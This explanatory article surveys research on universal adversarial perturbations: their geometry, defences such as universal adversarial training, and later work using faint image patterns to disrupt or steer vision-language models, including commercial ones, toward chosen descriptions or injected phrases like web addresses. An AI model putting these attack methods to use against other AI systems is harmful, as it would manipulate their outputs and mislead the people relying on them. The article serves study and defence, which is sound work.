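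The perturbed images received some of the thousand labels more often than others. For each class, the researchers recorded the wrong label GoogLeNet gave its images most often. The classes fell into separate groups, and most classes within a group shared the same wrong label. The attack is untargeted, so nobody had chosen these dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which a fixed step from many images is likely to reach. This remains a hypothesis because they did not measure the regions.

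### Small, but far from minimal

The ℓ2 norms of different perturbations show how much length universality costs:

| Vector | Approximate ℓ2 norm | Share of image norm |
|---|---|---|
| Average ImageNet image | 50,000 | 100% |
| Random noise that changes a typical image's label | 20,000 | 40% |
| Universal perturbation | 2,000 | 4% |
| Minimal perturbation of one image | 50 to 135 | 0.1% to 0.27% |

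The figure for random noise is a theoretical estimate. In an image with d pixel values, random noise needs roughly √d times the norm of the minimal perturbation to change the label. For 150,528 values, √d is 388, so a noise norm of 20,000 implies a minimal perturbation norm of about 50. The average perturbation for CaffeNet in the DeepFool experiments was larger, at 0.27% of the image norm, or about 135. But 50 may be too high for some networks, since SuperDeepFool's median perturbation for ResNet-50 is 23 on this scale.

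A universal perturbation is about a tenth as long as comparable random noise, but 15 to 40 times as long as a minimal perturbation. In a direct test on CaffeNet with both at a norm of 2,000, random noise changed 10% of the labels and the universal perturbation changed about 85%. The gap between universal and single-image attacks is smaller in ℓ∞, where Shafahi and colleagues put typical sizes at 10 and 2 respectively. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the limits of 2,000 and 10 to keep the patterns hard to see and did not measure the minimum, so a smaller perturbation might reach the same fooling rates.

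### Later ways of computing the pattern

Shafahi and colleagues replaced the DeepFool steps with ordinary gradient steps that raise the network's average loss over small batches of images. Because the loss on one image can grow without limit and outweigh all the others, they capped the loss per image, which favors perturbations that fool many images.

Both methods used the same 5,000 images and ten passes. On VGG-16, the older algorithm reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 36.0%, while the new one reduced it to 22.5% in about a sixth of the time. On GoogLeNet, the new method was also stronger and ran 20 times faster. The older algorithm probably performed worse in this test than it can. Its original paper reports a fooling rate of 78.3%, which leaves only 21.7% of labels unchanged and is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 36.0%.

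Other researchers train a generative network to turn random noise into many different universal perturbations. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018) used singular vectors, the input directions that a hidden layer amplifies most. Data-free methods use no sample images and instead look for a pattern that strongly activates every layer by itself. Shafahi and colleagues describe the resulting perturbations as slightly weaker than those computed from images.

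A printed pattern also has to work from different angles and distances and under different lighting, so researchers usually optimise it over many simulated views at once. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, did this for patches on simulated bus shelters and billboards and tested them on three driving models. Patches computed for one model were 73% to 91% as successful on another model as on the one they were computed for. These patches are easy to see, so the results provide little evidence about faint perturbations.

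### Defences

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first tried to make VGG-F more resistant by training it on perturbed images. They computed ten universal perturbations for the network and trained it for five more passes over the data, adding one of the ten to about half of the images. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. A second round of training gave 80.0%, and further rounds never improved on 76.2%.

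*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) attributes such weak results to the fixed patterns. A network can learn to ignore ten fixed patterns and remain vulnerable to an eleventh. Ordinary adversarial training instead computes new perturbations as the network changes.

Universal adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, keeps the pattern up to date. It maintains one shared perturbation throughout training. For each batch of images, it adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, then adjusts the perturbation to raise the loss again. This takes about twice as long as standard training. A cheaper version gets both adjustments from a single gradient computation and adds almost no time. The researchers tested both on the ImageNet network AlexNet, computing a new universal perturbation for each trained network:

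| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal adversarial training | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Cheaper version | 48.4% | 28.3% |

The full method removed most of the damage, at a cost of seven percentage points on ordinary images.

Ordinary adversarial training also helps. A universal perturbation is one of the many perturbations within its size limit, so a network that resists all of them on an image also resists the universal one. On CIFAR-10, a network that Shafahi and colleagues tested after strong single-image adversarial training kept 86.1% accuracy under universal attack. Universal training kept 91.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary images was also higher, at 93.5% against 87.25%. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, likewise found ordinary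 adversarial training "surprisingly effective", but it gave up more accuracy than their own version, which trains against perturbations that several images share. On ImageNet, ordinary adversarial training was hardly an option in 2018, since Shafahi and colleagues knew of no model that could resist single-image perturbations as large as 10 in ℓ∞.

A more recent defence repairs a trained network with at most 5% of the original amount of training data. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, observed that a universal perturbation concentrates the activity of a network's deeper layers in unusually few units. They altered ordinary images to produce the same concentration and fine-tuned the network to label these images correctly. Across seven networks, the repair reduced the average success rate of targeted universal perturbations from 79.4%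 to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two percentage points.

The repair was better at preventing attackers from choosing the network's output than at preventing errors. On the ImageNet network VGG-19, the perturbations produced the attacker's chosen label in only 7.7% of cases after the repair, but accuracy was 43.1% on perturbed images, compared with about 66% on ordinary ones.

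### Disrupting and steering vision-language models

The difference between disruption and steering matters even more for vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Many answer in free text rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels, so researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack, and reported success rates depend heavily on that decision.

Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, counted any wrong answer as a success. They tested questions about several images at once, adding universal perturbations to two of the images with an ℓ∞ limit of 12 on the 0 to 255 scale. The average success rate over seven open models was 75.8%. Some of these errors may be ones the models make without any attack, because the rate on the model used to compute the perturbations, 71.9%, was no higher than on the other six. On NLVR2, a set of true-or-false questions,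 the rate was 59.7%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. The perturbations seem to deprive the models of information more than they push them towards a particular answer.

*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) counts an attack as successful when the model no longer ranks the right caption first for an image, or the right image first for a caption. Its main results are for a universal image perturbation combined with the replacement of one word in the caption. Against ALBEF and TCL, two models not used to compute the attack, the combination succeeded in 41% to 77% of cases. The image perturbation alone succeeded in 20% to 24%, and the changed word alone in 23% to 69%. Most of the effect on these models therefore came from the text.

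Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured disruption and steering separately. They computed universal patterns intended to make a model produce one of seven phrases, such as a web address or an advertising slogan. They then added the patterns to seven images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers with and without the pattern:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording of the answer changed noticeably | 66.4% |
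| Answer changed substantially, according to a language model | 46.6% |
| Answer contained anything related to the chosen phrase | 0.756% |
| Answer contained the phrase itself, or nearly so | 0.030% |

The last row represents two answers out of 6,615. The few steering successes came mostly from images that already contained text, such as a scanned bill or a screenshot of code. The four small open models in the test were all far from the 66.4% average. Three changed their wording on at least 98.6% of pairs, and the fourth, BLIP-2, never did. Liu and Lao suspect that BLIP-2 discards the pattern when it shrinks the image and compresses it into a few internal units, but they did not test this.

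Liu and Lao's results do not show that universal perturbations in general are bad at steering a model toward a chosen output. They used a second network to turn each computed pattern into faint noise, and they think this step erased much of the intended phrase. Producing an exact phrase is also hard.

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to make commercial models describe any image as if it resembled a chosen target image. For each of 100 targets, they used open models and 20 images to compute one perturbation with an ℓ∞ limit of 16, then tested it on 30 new images. The attack succeeded in 61.7% of cases on GPT-4o, 56.7% on Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% on a Claude model.

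An attack counted as successful here if the model's descriptions of the perturbed image and of the target had a similarity score above 0.3, which is a low bar. On GPT-4o, the average score was 0.27. Its descriptions contained at least one of the target's three keywords in 52.0% of cases, but all three in only 9.9%. The perturbations still steered the output far more than Liu and Lao's did, and on larger models.

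Perturbations computed for a single image steer models more effectively. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five newer models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. But these perturbations rarely work on other images. When Lu and colleagues tested an earlier single-image method on GPT-4o, it succeeded 93.0% of the time on the images used to compute the perturbations and 3.3% of the time on new ones.

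## What the perturbations show about the shape of decision boundaries

A universal perturbation changes most labels at about a tenth of the length required for random noise to do the same. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that this would be impossible if the decision boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, because a fixed pattern would then do no better than noise. The boundaries must have something in common, but accounts of what it is differ.

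### Shared normal vectors

An ℓ2-minimal perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so it gives the direction of the boundary's normal vector at that point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed such perturbations for many ImageNet images on CaffeNet, scaled each to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly the columns line up with each of a set of perpendicular directions. For a linear classifier with two classes, all columns lie along one line, so only one singular value is above zero. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, whereas those for columns pointing in random directions fall slowly. Most of CaffeNet's normal vectors therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

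The researchers then drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the subspace of the top 100 directions and added it to new images. This vector changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for random noise of the same norm and 85% for the universal perturbation from their algorithm. They attributed the gap between 38% and 85% to the algorithm choosing a particular direction within the subspace.

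In a follow-up, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, worked out how much shared normals can explain. Suppose that every image is at distance 1 from the boundary, that the boundary is flat near each image, and that all the normal vectors lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then there is a vector v with

‖v‖₂ ≤ √(e·m) / δ

such that, for at least a share 1 − δ of images, either adding or subtracting v changes the label. Here e is about 2.718. The size grows with √m because a random vector of length L in m dimensions typically extends only about L/√m along any given normal. The choice between adding and subtracting also matters. With two classes and one flat boundary, a step that carries one class across moves the other class farther away.

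For m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 82, but real universal perturbations are only 15 to 40 times as long as a minimal perturbation. Part of this gap comes from looseness in the proof, since a direct calculation shows that a random vector of length 40 would be enough. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the normals to a deep network's decision boundaries usually span more dimensions than there are classes. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, the bound therefore rises to at least 261, not far below the length of about 388 that random noise needs. Flat boundaries thus leave much of the effect unexplained.

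### Shared curvature

An image can reach a flat boundary only by moving towards it, but it can also reach a boundary that bends around it by moving sideways. Let r be the minimal perturbation, again of length 1, and let κ measure how strongly the boundary bends towards the image. In the simplest version of the 2017 model, v changes the label if

r·(v − r) + κ‖v − r‖² ≥ 0

The published definition of the model has the opposite inequality sign, but the proof uses the one given here. If v is perpendicular to r, the first term is −1 and the second is κ(‖v‖² + 1). With κ = 0, the sum stays negative however long v is. With κ = 0.1, the sum reaches zero when v has length 3, and −v works as well as v. Curvature can therefore let a single vector fool the classifier on most images, whichever sign it has.

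The second theorem assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which, for almost every image, the boundary has curvature of at least κ along all but a share β of directions. Some vector v then changes at least a share 1 − δ − β of the labels, with

‖v‖₂ ≤ √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

The first term allows for vectors that point slightly away from the boundary. It shrinks as m grows, because a random vector in a larger subspace is closer to perpendicular to any given r. With m = 100, δ = 0.2 and κ = 0.1, the bound is 2.1 + 3.2, or about 5.3, compared with 82 for flat boundaries.

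The value 0.1 is an illustration. A κ between about 0.008 and 0.025 would put the bound in the observed range of 15 to 40, but the researchers did not measure κ on this scale. They tested the idea more directly on a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. For 100 training images, they computed the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the boundary bends at the end of each minimal perturbation. They averaged these matrices and kept the directions with the largest positive curvature. When they kept only a few directions, the boundary also bent towards the image along most of them for 1,000 other images.

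Random vectors from this subspace changed nearly 85% of the labels, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs. The original algorithm reached a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals changed fewer labels. The original algorithm is not designed to find curvature, but cross-sections of the decision boundary for both LeNet and CaffeNet showed that its universal perturbations followed strongly curved directions, while the boundary was nearly flat along random ones.

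The curved subspaces for LeNet and Network in Network partly overlapped, which helps explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks. Each subspace also contains many different universal perturbations, which is consistent with the weak results of training on ten fixed patterns.

### Directions the network uses to classify

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, accepted that the curved directions are shared, but argued that the network relies on these directions to recognise classes and that universal perturbations use them too.

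Jetley and colleagues looked for curved directions separately for each class. Moving an image either way along the most positively curved direction for a class raised that class's score, until most images received its label. One such direction for "frog" was a faint diamond striping that made the network label a CIFAR-10 deer as a frog. Negatively curved directions moved images out of the class, while flat directions had almost no effect. When a class's score was plotted against the length of the step, the curve had nearly the same shape for every image. The network seems to respond to the amount of striping largely regardless of what else is in the picture. This would also explain why universal perturbations push images towards a few dominant labels, since each direction favours a particular class.

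If this account is right, removing the vulnerable directions should also remove information that the network needs. Jetley and colleagues projected images onto subspaces and found that a fairly small number of strongly curved directions often determined the network's decision. When they restricted DeepFool to directions that contributed little to classification, it needed much larger perturbations.

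A common defence shrinks each image and enlarges it again before classification. The table shows the results of testing this defence with AlexNet on 2,000 ImageNet images, using DeepFool perturbations computed for the undefended network.

| Width after shrinking, in pixels | Accuracy on ordinary images | Fooling rate | Fooling rate, perturbation 10 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% |
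| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 88.30% |

DeepFool's perturbations barely cross the decision boundary, so losing a small part of one is enough to make it fail. This helps explain why shrinking images to 200 pixels appears to stop two-thirds of the attacks while lowering accuracy by two points. Lengthening the perturbations restored most of their effect, and they were still small, at 2% of the image norm or less. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence for the theory, since shrinking an image also destroys ordinary detail.

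Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the link between boundaries and useful features by changing the training data in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020). In an artificial dataset with 100 dimensions, only one direction separated the classes. A trained network had a median boundary distance of 2.5 along that direction and 12.4 when the perturbation had to avoid it. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's boundary was close for perturbations made of broad, smooth patterns (low frequencies) and far for those made of fine detail (high frequencies). Swapping low and high frequencies in every training image largely swapped the short and long distances too, so the data, and not just the network's design, determine where the boundary is close.

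Their results agree with Jetley and colleagues that networks form boundaries along the features they use, but qualify the claim that suppressing these directions must reduce accuracy. When the higher frequencies were removed from CIFAR-10 images, leaving a quarter of the frequency components, a network trained on ordinary images labelled only 27.45% of the filtered test images correctly. A network trained on filtered images became insensitive to high frequencies, yet its accuracy on ordinary test images was 89.67%, only about three points lower than usual. Suppressing a direction can therefore reduce accuracy much less if the network is trained without it. An attacker can still exploit the low-frequency features that the second network uses to classify images.

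Two recent studies also suggest that the conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the setting. Zhang, Peng and Yang (*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, 2026) analysed a statistical model in which the probability of a class changes more smoothly in some directions than in others. They proved that the least smooth direction determines how fast the unavoidable damage from an attack grows with its size. For some attack sizes, a method with the best possible guarantee on ordinary inputs cannot also have the best guarantee under attack. But Burfitt and colleagues varied one training setting in convolutional networks and found that the more accurate networks had decision boundaries with a smaller total surface area, so accuracy does not in itself require a more complicated boundary.

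### How much class information a universal perturbation contains

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, measured the extent to which universal perturbations exploit what a network has learned. They computed targeted perturbations for a ResNet-18 trained on ten broad ImageNet classes. When magnified, the universal ones showed recognisable patches, such as birds or the heads of dogs and cats, and the most recognisable patches were the most effective on their own. The universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted across the image. Perturbations made for single images looked like noise, and a shift of more than eight pixels reduced their success rate to the 10% expected by chance.

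Universal perturbations, which have recognisable patterns, carried less information about the classes than single-image perturbations. Park and colleagues gave each training image a random label and added a perturbation towards that label, so that only the perturbations connected images with labels. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary ones. Networks trained with single-image perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 23.2% for those trained with universal perturbations. Accuracy had already fallen to 34.3% with perturbations computed to work on 16 images at once, although clear patterns appeared only with about 64 images or more.

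The 23.2% is well above chance, so universal perturbations contain features that help to identify classes, as Jetley and colleagues proposed. But they contain only a small part of what the network has learned. Jetley and colleagues saw simple textures in the patterns, with no clear link to the class, while Park and colleagues saw parts of animals and vehicles. Much of this difference may come from the methods, since Park and colleagues optimised each pattern for a target class and Jetley and colleagues displayed individual curved directions. Park and colleagues also found that their universal perturbations transferred less well to other networks than single-image perturbations did.

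### The boundary around a single image

Studies of universal perturbations look for directions that many images share. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) mapped the boundaries around individual images. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. They did this for a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet, each with and without adversarial training.

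The table shows how many of the 100 images had changed label at a given ℓ2 length, for the first and tenth directions on ResNet-50. The counts follow from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report.

| Length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
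| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

On the standard network, the tenth direction was almost as dangerous as the first at a length of 0.25. The distance to the decision boundary kept growing slowly up to the fiftieth direction. In 100 random combinations of the directions sampled for each image, the distance usually changed smoothly between them, though the boundary was sometimes much farther away.

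These results count against an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets. If they did, a search restricted to perpendicular directions would soon stop finding them nearby. However, fifty directions are a small part of a space with 3,072 dimensions, and the distances for random combinations include only boundary points with valid pixel values. On the standard network, as few as 40% of the sampled directions had such a point.

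The number of directions also shows that the boundary is not flat. In a linear classifier with ten classes, nine directions account for every change in the gaps between scores, so a search for the shortest perturbations, each perpendicular to the earlier ones, would find none after the ninth, ignoring limits on pixel values. A network with 50 such directions must have a boundary that wraps part of the way around the image or approaches it in several separate places.

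### Negative average curvature

Paiton and colleagues also measured the curvature itself, at boundary points in ten directions around each of 50 images. ReLU networks have boundaries made of flat pieces, so the researchers trained versions with smooth units. Every boundary point curved positively in some directions and negatively in others. In the standard networks, the average curvature near images was mostly negative, meaning the boundary bent away from the image more than towards it. This seems to contradict the explanation that universal perturbations arise from positive curvature.

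They also questioned the earlier measurements, testing two formulas on a sphere of radius R, where every curvature should be 1/R. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, where the right answer is 0.1, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis gave an average error of about 150,000. A 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues also failed, but its average error in n dimensions was only 1/(nR), exactly the error that results from adding one extra value of zero to the correct curvatures.

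The 2017 experiment on shared curvature used a different version of the curvature formula, which leaves out a division by the length of the gradient. This makes the sizes of its curvatures unreliable but not their signs, because the missing divisor is positive. The fooling rate does not depend on the scale of the curvatures. Random vectors from the subspace changed nearly 85% of the labels on new images, and that result holds regardless of how the researchers found the subspace.

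A negative average is also compatible with positive curvature in a few shared directions. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 curvatures at each point. If 50 of them were 0.1 and the rest −0.005, the average would be about −0.003, even though the boundary would bend strongly towards the image in 50 directions. If the nearest boundary point is at distance D from the image, the curvature towards the image there cannot exceed 1/D, because the boundary would otherwise come closer than D. Curvature away from the image has no such limit, which may help lower the average.

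The new measurements therefore rule out a boundary that bends towards images in most directions, but the shared-curvature argument does not require such a boundary. The measurements do not confirm the argument either, because Paiton and colleagues chose directions separately for each image and did not measure curvature along universal perturbations. Even within the subspaces they found, the average curvature in standard networks tended to be negative.

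### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from images and made it flatter, especially near them. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training affected distance and curvature much more than the choice between the two architectures did. It also changed which classes lay nearby. On ResNet-50, the wrong labels within the first 50 directions became more varied for eight of the ten classes.

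This large change results from training images that differ only slightly from the originals. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the perturbations used in training consisted almost entirely of low frequencies, yet the boundary moved farthest in the high frequencies. They concluded that small shifts in the training images can hide some features from the network, which then stops forming boundaries along them. The effect can also be local: when they replaced just 100 CIFAR-10 training images with DeepFool versions and continued training, the boundary moved much farther from those images along the original perturbations. It changed far less near a set of 1,000 unmodified images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

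Adversarial training has also been found to protect against universal perturbations. A flatter decision boundary could explain this, since it leaves less curvature for them to exploit. But the training in these experiments also moved the boundary farther from the images, which would offer some protection by itself.
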